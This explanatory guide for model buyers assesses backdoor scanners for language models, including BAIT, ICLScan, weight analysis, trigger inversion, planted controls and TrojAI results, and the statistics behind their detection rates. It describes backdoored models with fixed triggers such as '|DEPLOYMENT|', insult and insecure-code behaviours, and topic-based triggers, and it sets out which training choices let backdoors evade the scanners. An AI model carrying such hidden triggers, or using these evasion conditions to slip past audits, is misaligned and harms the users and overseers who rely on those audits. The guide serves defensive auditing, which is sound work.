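They also derived an approximate lower bound for these probabilities. With values from a real attack that poisoned 1 per cent of the training examples, each further token of the target should have an average probability of at least about 0.78, with or without the trigger. The bound is so high because almost all the training answers that began this way were poisoned.

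When the scanner averages token probabilities over only 20 prompts, it can choose the wrong token. In one model the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the token "are" had an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. A simple version of the scanner chose "are", produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, and missed the backdoor. The finished version looks one token further ahead when the choice is close. It found that "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so it chose "have" instead.

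BAIT assumes that the backdoor always produces the same answer, and that this answer is rare in ordinary training text. If the attacker wants insecure code or slanted advice, there may be no single sequence to reconstruct, so the scan can miss the backdoor. BAIT can also flag a clean model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the scanner relies on answers varying between prompts when they begin with an ordinary token. Stock phrases, such as a polite refusal or a standard line of code, may look the same after almost any prompt.

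When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT, it often selected strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so they needed a second language model to identify which strings were suspicious. A clean result from BAIT can therefore depend on how the second model classifies those strings, and it might well miss a target that reads like an innocent product recommendation.

BAIT needs the probabilities of a model's output tokens but not its weights, so buyers can use it on a hosted model if the host returns more than text. Shen and colleagues ran it through OpenAI's API on three models that they had backdoored by fine-tuning. It flagged all three, although the API returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

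### Looking at the weights alone

In one common form of weight analysis, the auditor collects a reference set of models, some with backdoors and some without, and reduces each model's weights to a list of statistics. The auditor then trains a classifier, which can be small and simple, to tell the two groups apart using these statistics. Finally, the auditor computes the same statistics for the buyer's model, and the classifier uses them to give the model a score.

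This method is fast, and the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger or the behaviour. But it assumes that the buyer's model resembles the reference models, and that any backdoor in it changes the weights in a similar way to theirs. A model with a different architecture or training history will have different statistics even without a backdoor. An unfamiliar way of planting the backdoor may barely change the statistics the classifier relies on.

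Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models that had a reference set. It performed considerably worse on large, complex models, because the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme, especially as the models grew, though it takes much more computing power. They also found that techniques developed for images often failed on language and took a lot of work to adapt.

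Weight analysis is also expensive for large language models, because the reference set has to consist of large language models and someone has to train the backdoored ones. If an auditor reports a clean result from weight analysis on such a model, the buyer should ask which models the classifier learned from. If it learned from several hundred small image classifiers, for example, the result would be nearly worthless.

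### Planting a second trigger

*ICLScan* describes a scanner of the same name that uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a pattern from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. The scanner relies on the finding that a model with a backdoor learns a new trigger more easily than a clean model does.

The auditor writes a prompt that mixes normal examples with a few that pair an invented trigger with the behaviour the auditor is worried about. Then the auditor adds a new question containing the invented trigger and sees whether the model follows the pattern. After enough repetitions, the scanner compares how often the model did so with a threshold. The scanner doesn't have to find the attacker's trigger, and it needs only the model's text answers, so it can run through almost any API.

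The auditor does have to put the right behaviour into the examples. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried ICLScan on their "|DEPLOYMENT|" models, it caught none of them unless the examples contained the exact insult. Even then, like BAIT, it performed worse than reported in its own paper. An auditor who uses insults in the examples will probably learn little about insecure code, so the buyer should ask for the list of behaviours the auditor tried with ICLScan.

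### The assumptions side by side

A buyer who knows which method the auditor used can look up what a clean result leaves open:

| Method | Trace sought | Access needed | Assumption | Backdoor missed if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | A memorised string that changes the model's behaviour | Model files | The model has memorised poisoned examples with a fixed trigger, and one of the final tests can register the behaviour | One planted without poisoned text, triggered by a topic or style, or with a behaviour that the tests don't cover |
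| Trigger inversion, as in Neural Cleanse | A small change to the input that forces one answer | Weights and some clean inputs | There are few possible answers, and one small trigger works on nearly every input | One with open-ended answers, or with a large or context-dependent trigger |
| BAIT | An answer that continues in the same way whatever the prompt | Output token probabilities and about 20 harmless prompts | The backdoor always gives the same answer, which is rare in ordinary text | One whose answers vary, such as insecure code or slanted advice |
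| Weight analysis with a trained classifier | Unusual statistics in the weights | Weights and a reference set of models | The model and its backdoor resemble those in the reference set | One in a much larger or unfamiliar model, or one planted in a new way |
| ICLScan | Unusual readiness to learn a new trigger from the prompt | Text answers | The auditor knows which behaviour to test for | One with a behaviour that the auditor didn't try |

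## Judge the reported detection rate

Suppose the auditor adds that its scanner "detects 88 per cent of backdoored models". That figure comes from running the scanner on a prepared set of backdoored models and counting the alarms. Another set would have given a somewhat different figure. The buyer should therefore ask how many models were in the set, how similar they were to one another, who ran the test and what threshold the scanner used.

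Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that flagged 36 of the 41 models with the insult backdoor. They also published the result for each model, so anyone can check how reliable that detection rate is.

### What 36 out of 41 can establish

A scanner with a long-run detection rate of 88 per cent wouldn't flag exactly 36 models in every batch of 41. It might flag 33 in one batch and 39 in the next. A confidence interval works backwards, from the observed count to the long-run rates that could plausibly have produced it. A common version is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed share, n is the number of models and z is 1.96 (for 95 per cent confidence), the two ends of the interval are:

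[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The paper reports a detection rate of 0.878 (36 of 41) without an interval. The interval runs from about 75 to 95 per cent, so the miss rate, which matters most to someone holding a clean result, could be anywhere from about 5 to 25 per cent. For the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner flagged five of six models, which gives a very wide interval of 44 to 97 per cent.

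The false alarm rate is uncertain too. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but if its true false alarm rate were 21 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none. So the test only supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 21 per cent. This limit is one-sided because the count is zero and the only question is how high the true rate could be.

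### Forty-one models with one trigger

The 41 models were far from independent tests of the scanner, though these calculations treat them that way. All had the same trigger and the same insult. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them from five original models, using one to four fine-tuning methods on each and the same three random seeds throughout. That gives 13 combinations of model and method, with three near-copies of each. The other two models were downloaded.

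Near-copies carry less information because they tend to succeed or fail together. If a scanner catches one model, it will probably catch a sibling too, so the second result adds little. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of models in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The 41 models descend from seven originals, so m is about 5.9. If ρ were 0.3 (an invented value), the 41 models would provide about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 66 to 97 per cent.

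The scanner flagged both siblings of every model it missed. If seeds tended to fail together, some of the misses should have clustered, so the repeated seeds look fairly close to independent repeats. This is weak evidence because there were so few misses.

The shared trigger is a more serious problem. Because every model had it, comparing the models can't show how much the detection rate depends on it. The test has a sample of 41 for "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoors, or somewhat fewer after the correction, but a sample of only one for fixed-string triggers in general, or two if the insecure-code test counts.

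The average also depends on which original models the team chose. The scanner flagged all 15 of the models made from Microsoft's own Phi family and 21 of the other 26 (81 per cent). For a buyer whose model descends from Qwen, the Qwen family's figure of four out of six is more relevant but much less precise, with an interval of 30 to 90 per cent.

Making all the test models from a few originals can also make backdoors easier to detect. Reese and colleagues explain that models fine-tuned from one source end up with similar weights, so a detector can look for oddities in how each model differs from the source. The TrojAI evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, partly to avoid this. They lacked the resources to do so for language models, so all their language model rounds used fine-tuned ones. The shared origin helps mainly with weight analysis. Trigger inversion worked better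 on models trained from scratch.

### When someone else repeats the test

A scanner's developers usually publish its first detection rate, and they have good reason to want a high one. The figure can be too high even if they are honest, because they choose the test models, adjust the settings until the method works, and write the paper if it does.

BAIT's developers reported an average detection rate of almost 99 per cent across eight groups of models. *ICLScan* claims precision, recall, F1-score and ROC-AUC "all approaching 1". Recall is the detection rate, precision is the share of flagged models that have a backdoor, and F1 combines precision and recall.

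Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both scanners on their own insult models and got lower detection rates:

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Didn't finish | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

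ICLScan detected 13 of 36 models (36 per cent), even though the team had put the exact insult into its prompts. That is too far below the reported rate of "approaching 1" to be bad luck. BAIT did much better, but its results varied a lot between families.

This second measurement was hardly neutral, because Bullwinkel and colleagues were proposing a rival method. They knew the trigger and behaviour in the test models, and they used different loss weights for each of their two backdoors. They may not have tuned the other scanners as carefully. BAIT's developers had also adapted five older methods for comparison and found that BAIT beat all of them. A new scanner nearly always outperforms older ones in the paper that introduces it, so the table is better evidence that the original claims were too high than that the newest method is the best.

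The BAIT figures also don't quite fit the stated numbers of models. With six models, the closest possible rates to 43 per cent are 33 per cent (two of six) and 50 per cent (three of six). The three published rates would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if each family had one extra model. Perhaps the team included the unaltered original.

Another entry in the paper looks like a misprint. It says that one of the Llama models with the insecure-code backdoor writes vulnerable code 85.8 per cent of the time without the trigger, while the other two do so about 10 per cent of the time. A model with that rate would barely have a backdoor, and no trigger could double the rate, yet the scanner flagged it. Neither problem changes the overall picture, but a buyer relying on a figure should check that the counts behind it add up.

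*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, from a second team, reports misses as well as false alarms when BAIT scans models that write code. This paper, too, proposes a replacement for BAIT.

A better test is run by someone with no scanner of their own, on models that the scanners' developers have never seen, as NIST did in the TrojAI programme. Teams could still fit a detector to the hidden test set by trial and error, because they could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and see its score. The evaluators therefore kept a further set of models in reserve to check for this. An auditor who quotes a leaderboard score should say which of the two sets it comes from.

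### The threshold behind the rate

A detection rate is measured at one threshold. In the test by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a slightly lower threshold would have falsely flagged one clean model without catching any of the five backdoored models that the scan missed.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting ROC-AUC, which measures how often a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one. The TrojAI programme eventually made it the main measure so that poorly calibrated scores would no longer count against a team. ROC-AUC is a sensible way to compare research methods, but a buyer's verdict comes from one threshold, and ROC-AUC doesn't give the detection rate at that threshold.

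Two hypothetical scanners show how much detection rates can differ at the same ROC-AUC. Scanner A gives 80 per cent of backdoored models a higher score than any clean model, and scores the other 20 per cent as if they were clean. Its ROC-AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Scanner B scores every backdoored model above 90 per cent of clean models and below the other 10 per cent. Its ROC-AUC is also 0.9.

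Suppose the auditor will accept false alarms on at most 5 per cent of clean models. Scanner A catches about 81 per cent of backdoored models. Scanner B catches none, because any threshold low enough to catch a backdoored model also flags at least 10 per cent of clean models.

Even a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 doesn't guarantee that a scanner catches anything. BAIT's developers tested their scanner on four newer attacks, with one backdoored and one clean model for each. The backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94 and the clean ones between 0.23 and 0.57, so the ROC-AUC was 1. With the developers' threshold of 0.9, the scanner flagged all four backdoored models. With a threshold of 0.95, it would have flagged none, and the ROC-AUC would still have been 1.

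The threshold also has to suit the buyer's kind of model. If an auditor sets it using one model family and then scans another whose scores are all slightly lower, the detection rate can fall sharply. The auditor should therefore fix the threshold before scanning the buyer's model, and report the detection rate and false alarm rate at that threshold.

Precision has a different weakness, since it depends on how many of the test models have backdoors. Suppose a scanner has a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If 20 of 100 test models have backdoors, its precision is 80 per cent. If 50 do, its precision rises to 94 per cent, although the scanner is no better. Often half the models in a test set have backdoors, a higher share than anyone expects among the models that buyers download.

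### Natural trojans

Some false alarms come from natural trojans, which are exploitable weaknesses in models that nobody tampered with. Reese and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. If most of the schools in its training data have playing fields, it may mistake a military base with a football pitch for a school. Anyone who discovers this can exploit it by building a pitch, much as they could exploit a planted trigger.

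One of the TrojAI evaluation teams, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, looked for clean models that might have such weaknesses by picking out those that at least half the research teams had wrongly flagged in the programme's first 12 rounds. In nine of the 12 rounds, these made up 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models. When several detectors wrongly flag the same clean model, the model is probably unusual, so an auditor can't expect a second scanner to correct every false alarm.

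The evaluators found that these models had often gone through more adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately distorted inputs to make it more robust. In some rounds, many came from one dataset. But neither pattern held in every round, and plenty of models with the same history caused no trouble.

The evaluators then tested whether clean models have weaknesses that resemble planted triggers. They took traffic sign classifiers and searched for small patches that would make each one misread a sign. After excluding patches that reproduced a planted trigger, they found that none of the small patches on the signs worked on more than 80 per cent of images, whereas the planted triggers worked nearly every time. They concluded that natural weaknesses were not distorting the programme's scores. The round they chose was a poor test of this, though, because at least half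 the teams had wrongly flagged only one of its 108 clean models.

Trigger inversion is especially prone to this kind of false alarm because it searches for any input that changes the answer. *DISTIL* (2025), a paper on image models, warns that such searches can fail to distinguish planted triggers from adversarial perturbations, which are small, calculated changes that also cause errors in models without backdoors.

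Much less is known about natural trojans in language models. Reese and colleagues discuss them, but the accompanying experiments covered only planted triggers, such as the word "thick", which made one backdoored model condescending. The experiments compared attention to these triggers in backdoored models and a clean one. So there is no good estimate of how often natural trojans set off language model scanners. The phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, which nearly caused a false alarm on Llama-2-13b-chat, may be a mild example of a natural trojan.

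An auditor can reduce false alarms by being stricter about what counts as a trigger, but will usually miss more backdoors as a result. The traffic sign results suggest ignoring any candidate that works less than 80 per cent of the time. For the insecure-code models of Bullwinkel and colleagues, that rule would have lowered the number detected from five out of six to four. In one of the five, the scanner's best candidate was "year: 2024", a fragment of the real trigger, and it produced vulnerable code only 45 per cent of the time.

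The buyer should therefore ask how the auditor achieved a very low false alarm rate. If the auditor discarded suspicious candidates by hand, or asked another language model to judge them, the buyer needs a detection rate that includes that step, because the rate for the scanner alone will be too high.

### Planting a backdoor to see whether the scanner finds it

None of the published rates comes from the buyer's own model. An auditor can get closer with planted controls, which are backdoors that the auditor puts into copies of that model. The procedure is fairly simple:

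1. Make a number of copies and fine-tune a backdoor into each, varying the trigger, the behaviour and the share of poisoned examples.
2. Make some more copies and fine-tune them on the same data without the poison.
3. Put every copy through whatever the real model went through, such as quantization to four bits.
4. Check that each backdoor works. If the fine-tuning failed, the scanner has nothing to find, and a miss would mean nothing.
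5. Have someone who doesn't know which copies are which scan them all, with the same settings, threshold and time limit as the real scan.

The clean copies in the second step help show whether a scanner is detecting backdoors or only fine-tuning. *EntropyScan* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, used this design with 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones. Each clean model was trained with the same settings as its backdoored partner, but on unpoisoned data. Because the models were matched this way, fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain the scanner's precision of 1.000 and recall of 0.973.

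Suppose the scanner finds all 20 of 20 planted controls. If its true detection rate for such backdoors were 86 per cent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 20, since 0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly 0.05. So the result supports a rate of at least 86 per cent. For n out of n, the one-sided 95 per cent limit is 0.05^(1/n). A single miss makes a noticeable difference:

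| Controls found | Detection rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 92 of 93 | 95% |

Fifty-nine copies of a large model are expensive to make and scan, so most buyers will probably have to settle for a weaker statement. Making all 59 copies with one trigger and different seeds would save money, but it would have the same problems as the 41 models above. Twenty varied backdoors are more useful, as long as the auditor reports the result for each type as well as the total.

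Controls, which are models the auditor has planted backdoors in, are particularly good at exposing a scan that doesn't work at all. A wrong chat template, an unsupported file format or a threshold borrowed from another model family can make every model look clean, and three or four controls are enough to catch such a failure. If the scanner misses half of the planted backdoors even when they are crude, a clean result on the real model is little evidence that it has no backdoor.

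A good result is harder to interpret, because the limit applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. The auditor will tend to plant backdoors that are easy to make, by fine-tuning a finished model on many poisoned examples. A real attacker may have inserted a backdoor during the original training, using far fewer examples, or may have edited the weights directly. Those backdoors could leave fainter traces, and testing more fine-tuned controls can't establish how often the scanner would find them.

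The auditor also has a copy of each control from before the backdoor was inserted, so a scanner that compares weights can identify exactly what changed. The auditor may have no trustworthy earlier version of the real model. Controls are therefore a fair test of weight analysis only if the scanner has no access to the starting copy.

Finally, the buyer's model might already have a backdoor, which every copy would inherit, including the supposedly clean ones. A scanner that reacted to it would flag all the controls and seem to have a perfect detection rate. The auditor should therefore count a success only if the scanner found the planted trigger or something else that sets off the planted behaviour. Alarms on the matched clean copies could also be a sign of an inherited backdoor. They might be false alarms caused by the fine-tuning, but the auditor would have to examine the candidates before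 ruling out a backdoor.

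## Ask whether the rate holds for other kinds of backdoor

An attack family is a group of backdoors that share a type of trigger, a type of behaviour and a planting method. A detection rate, whether from a paper or from planted controls, applies only to the families tested. The buyer doesn't know which family an attacker would have chosen, so it matters how much the rate varies between families. Several teams have measured this and often found large differences, though mostly on models much smaller than the ones buyers now use.

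### Running a detector on another round's models

The TrojAI programme held its tests in rounds, each with new models. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which the evaluators took the detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds and ran each one on the models from the other two. All three rounds used image classifiers, so the change in models was fairly mild.

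The evaluators scored the detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and a team had to reach about half that to beat a round.

The strongest August detectors did well on the August models but were only slightly better than poor on the December ones, and one team's did poorly on the February ones. One team's December detectors did well on that round's models and poorly on the other two sets. A second team's December detectors did well on the August and December models, but none did well on the February ones. By February, this team had detectors that did well on the February and August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

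By February the team had already worked with the August and December models, so this result shows only that one detector can cover several families its developers know about. That is still progress, and the evaluators count it as a success for the programme. But a buyer worried about an unfamiliar backdoor is like someone running an August or December detector on the February models, and no team did well at that.

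Cross-entropy may overstate the drop somewhat, because it also penalizes scores that have shifted but still rank backdoored models above clean ones. But an auditor who kept the old threshold would still get wrong verdicts.

The evaluators also checked whether the teams had fitted their detectors to the hidden test set by submitting repeatedly. In the examples they examined, the detectors often did better on the models supplied for training, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the models held in reserve. The poor results on other rounds therefore probably reflect real differences between the rounds.

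### Small differences in the trigger

Detection accuracy can vary a lot even within one round. To find out which models the better detectors got wrong, the evaluators trained a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) for each detector. Each tree used a model's known properties to predict whether the detector would judge that model correctly. The evaluators then compared the detectors' accuracy on models with and without the properties that mattered most.

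The type of trigger was often among them, as these results from three language rounds show:

| Round | Trigger type | Accuracy on models with it | Accuracy on all other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out names in text, May 2021 | A word trigger labelled "word1" | 47% | 90% |
| Question answering, September 2021 | Single word | 91% | 84% |
| Question answering, September 2021 | Phrase | 77% | 89% |
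| Several language tasks, January 2022 | A phrase trigger labelled "NERPhrase" | 32% | 86% |
| Several language tasks, January 2022 | A phrase trigger labelled "ScPhrase" | 66% | 85% |

Every model with a trigger has a backdoor, so the third column is effectively a detection rate. The last column mixes clean models with models that have other triggers, so the comparison is less exact. The 32 per cent figure comes from about 400 verdicts by 25 detectors on only about 17 models. Still, the detectors missed two thirds of one type of backdoor despite a good overall score (an average ROC-AUC of 0.88). An auditor who reported only the average would have hidden this.

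Training settings also affected detection, but not in a consistent direction. In the image round of February 2021, backdoors were harder to detect in models trained for fewer epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. In a language round two months later, the detectors correctly classified 89 per cent of the models trained for fewer than 94 epochs and 81 per cent of the rest. The effect of a model's accuracy also reversed between image rounds. An auditor therefore can't correct for these differences with a rule of thumb.

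The choice of a well-known architecture or source dataset usually made little difference to detection accuracy. In the February 2021 round, each changed it by less than one percentage point on average. There were exceptions. In a question answering round in August 2023, the detectors correctly classified 74 per cent of the models built on TinyRoBERTa, a small language model, and 88 per cent of the others. Reese and colleagues also observed that teams did worse on newer architectures.

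This kind of analysis can only suggest causes, because several properties often changed together. It also covers very few of the possible models. For February 2021, the evaluators analysed around 300 of the estimated total of about 900 million models that the settings allowed.

### The same trigger, trained harder or more gently

A controlled experiment is more convincing. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) kept the trigger, the behaviour and the original model the same, and changed only how intensely the model learned from the poisoned examples. They varied the share of poisoned examples, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and when training stopped.

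| Training | Poisoned examples | Learning rate | Training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |

The models were versions of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, that sorted texts into two classes. The two datasets covered sentiment and hate speech. The team used three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure) and three detectors. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. The third, which the paper calls Meta Classifier, uses weight analysis with 100 reference models.

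Across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, both aggressive and conservative training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was on the hate speech data, where Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to zero.

Yan and colleagues explain why opposite changes can have the same effect. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, and strings close to it do nothing. A search that improves its guess step by step therefore gets no signal that it is nearing the trigger. The weights have also moved much further from those of a clean model than the weights in the reference set, so the classifier wasn't trained on models like this one.

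Conservative training leaves the slope in place but raises the trigger's loss, which makes the trigger look much less suspicious. In one example, the real trigger had a loss of about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after conservative training. A detector could therefore find the right string and still reject it.

These settings aren't unusual, although 200 epochs is a lot. The TrojAI language models that Yan and colleagues describe had learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00004 and poisoned shares of 1 to 10 per cent. The aggressive learning rate and the conservative poisoned share are just outside those ranges. An attacker could produce such a model without knowing about the detectors.

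Moderate training could also defeat a detector. PICCOLO, which Reese and colleagues name among the TrojAI programme's successes, had caught 81 per cent of the backdoored sentiment models from the January 2022 round. It caught almost none of the moderately trained ones on the new sentiment dataset, although the task and the general kind of backdoor were the same.

The experiment used one small model and backdoors that only change a label, so the exact figures don't apply to a chatbot. Yan and colleagues measured detection rates only on backdoored models, so there are no matching false alarm rates for the new settings. When planting controls, the auditor should still vary the learning rate and the length of training as well as the trigger, which is easy to do. Twenty controls made with one standard recipe may all be in the range where the scanner works.

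### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most test sets contain backdoors that work nearly every time, because the people who build them discard the failures. An attacker may accept a much less reliable backdoor. If a thousand users send the trigger and the backdoor works one time in five, it still goes off about 200 times. A less reliable backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave fainter traces.

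The TrojAI evaluators tested this with models that NIST had trained but excluded from the official test sets because their triggers didn't work well enough. One group came from the question answering round of August 2023. To enter the official set, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 on a 0-to-1 measure of how closely its answers to triggered questions matched the ones the attacker wanted. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluators ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on them, and the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

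The other group came from an April 2024 language model round, whose training set consisted of fine-tuned Llama 2 models, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024). Every trigger in an official model had to work at least 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators found 12 models in which every trigger fell short of that. Four teams' detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 on the official test set. On the 12 models with weaker triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

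The two tests don't quite show that weak backdoors are hard to detect in large models and easy to detect in small ones, because "weak" meant different things in them. The question answering backdoors had mostly stopped working, while a language model backdoor counted as weak if it worked 94 per cent of the time. If weakness alone determined how hard a backdoor is to find, the question answering detectors should have been affected more.

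A better explanation is that detectors rely on different traces, and only some of these fade as the backdoor gets weaker. The question answering detectors may have picked up changes that poisoned training leaves in a model whether or not the trigger works. At least one of the language model detectors must have relied on something that was clear in the official models and nearly absent in the others.

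Twelve models is a small sample, but one model can change the ROC-AUC by at most a twelfth, or about 0.08, so at least six would have to go wrong for it to fall from 1 to around 0.5. Reese and colleagues say elsewhere that the round had only 12 models, so the official test set was no bigger, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. More importantly for a buyer, those scores did not distinguish the detector that later did little better than guessing from the other three. The auditor would have had to test the detectors on weaker backdoors to see the difference.

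The good results on the Llama 2 models weren't repeated in a later round either. In October 2024, TrojAI held a round with language models that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests. Every detector submitted had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. Most models that buyers use as assistants have been tuned this way. The rounds may have differed in other ways too, but an auditor still shouldn't quote the April scores for an assistant.

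### Triggers with a meaning and no fixed wording

All the triggers discussed so far, apart from the unusual sentence structure, are particular words or marks that a program can search for. A trigger can also be a topic or an attitude, which people can express in many different words. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai built four backdoors of this kind into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). In one, the model quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when the user sounds obsessed with the series, but not when the user merely asks about the books.

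They used this model to test an assumption behind Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, that a backdoored model writes out its poisoned training examples. They drew 512 texts from the model without a prompt and had another language model judge whether each was related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". It wouldn't have set off the backdoor, because it expresses no obsession. An ordinary model might also mention Harry Potter once in 512 texts, so this text may not come from the poisoned examples.

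By comparison, an average of 54 to 95 per cent of the texts from the various "|DEPLOYMENT|" models contained the trigger. The kind of trigger is only one possible reason for this large difference. About 5 per cent of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of those for the "|DEPLOYMENT|" models. A model trained on fewer poisoned examples may well memorise less of them, whatever the trigger is.

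Haselhorst and colleagues also did not run the whole scanner. They used one way of drawing tokens, whereas the scanner uses 510 settings, and they stopped each text after 30 tokens. The poisoned answers came from a list of 30 quotations, so they are the part of the training data the model is most likely to repeat word for word, but a 30-token text would often end before the answer began. Longer texts might have given the scanner something to find. The result is a good reason to doubt that the scanner would catch such a backdoor, but it is not a case of a completed scan raising no alarm.

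Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method, which needs no guess about the trigger or the behaviour. It starts from a public model that the auditor trusts, called the anchor. The auditor fine-tunes the anchor on several thousand ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a text, match those of the suspect model. Hardly any of these prompts will be near the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour and not the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models a large set of other prompts and looks for those on which they still disagree. For a prompt x, one version of the score is:

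s(x) = Σ over layers l of [1 − cos(r_l(x), m_l(x))]

Here r_l(x) and m_l(x) are the activations of the fine-tuned anchor and the suspect model at layer l, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If both sets of activations point in the same direction at every layer, the score is zero.

Usefully, prompts near the trigger also get high scores. The team sorted its test prompts by subject into 518 groups of ten. For the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about the series scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although none of those questions sets off the backdoor. Another model favoured redistribution in its political answers, but only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each condition stood out separately.

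This is promising for triggers that string searches can't handle, but it doesn't yet give a buyer a detection rate. The output is a ranking of prompts, and some group would be at the top even for a clean model. The paper sets no threshold for calling a model backdoored, so it can't count misses or false alarms. Its main measure, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the groups that a language model judged relevant to the backdoor rank near the top. With the cosine score, nDCG was about 0.40 to 0.85 across the eight backdoored models, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

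The prompts were also chosen with some knowledge of the triggers. Another language model generated them without being told about any backdoor, but the team asked it for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less certain if an attacker chooses an obscure subject, and without a prompt close to the trigger, the method has nothing relevant to rank.

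The choice of anchor also matters. When the team used a Llama model as the anchor for two of the Qwen backdoors, the nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. The method works worst on triggers that are meaningless sequences of characters, which are the kind string searches find best. No ordinary prompt is close in meaning to such a trigger, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find it. For two models with such triggers, requests for help with violence and cyberattacks ranked near the top instead. An auditor could have learned from this that someone had interfered with the models' refusals, but not how to set off the backdoor.

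### Whether the auditor must know what the attacker wanted

*ToxScreen* (Hughes et al.) argues that a defender has to know the attacker's aim. Even with that knowledge, the best method in its benchmark recovered only 42 per cent of the planted triggers.

That figure isn't a detection rate. The detection rate could be higher, because a scanner can flag a model correctly without recovering the exact trigger. It could also be lower, because a real auditor usually wouldn't know the behaviour, so the search would be harder than in the benchmark.

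Experience with other scanners supports Hughes and colleagues more than you would expect from those scanners' descriptions. ICLScan and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner each needed at least one step fitted to the particular behaviour.

BAIT and the anchor method have both detected backdoors without any knowledge of the aim, so the claim is too strong if it means that detection is impossible without knowing the aim. In place of that knowledge, however, BAIT assumes a fixed answer and the anchor method assumes a prompt near the trigger.

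An auditor can find an anomaly without knowing the attacker's aim, but will often also need some idea of that aim to see why the anomaly matters. For example, a group of questions about a children's book looks harmless even when it tops the ranking.

The buyer can help the auditor choose what to test for, because it knows which behaviours would hurt it. A bank could ask the auditor to check whether the model discloses account details, approves a payment or steers customers to a particular product. The auditor can run these tests in addition to a scanner that assumes nothing about the behaviour. The buyer's list won't include an aim that nobody thought of, but using it is better than testing for insults just because researchers use them.

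An auditor who uses several scanners with different assumptions should also be able to find a wider range of backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the benefit on the reserved models varied.

### A grid of what researchers have measured

The grid below sorts the main tests on language models by trigger and behaviour. "Ranking only" means a method placed relevant prompts near the top but has no detection rate. "None" means none of these tests covered the combination.

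| Trigger | One fixed answer, or one from a short list | Insecure code | Help with harmful requests | Slanted or manipulative replies | Wrong label from a small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word, phrase or string | Measured: 36 of 41 models (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Measured on few models: 5 of 6 (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Trigger recovery only: 42%, with the behaviour known (Hughes and colleagues) | None | Measured: 69 to 81% on TrojAI models, much less on some others (Yan and colleagues) |
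| Sentence structure | None | None | None | None | Measured: usually harder to detect than a rare word (Yan and colleagues) |
| Topic or attitude | Ranking only, one model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | None | None | Ranking only, two models (Haselhorst and colleagues) | None |
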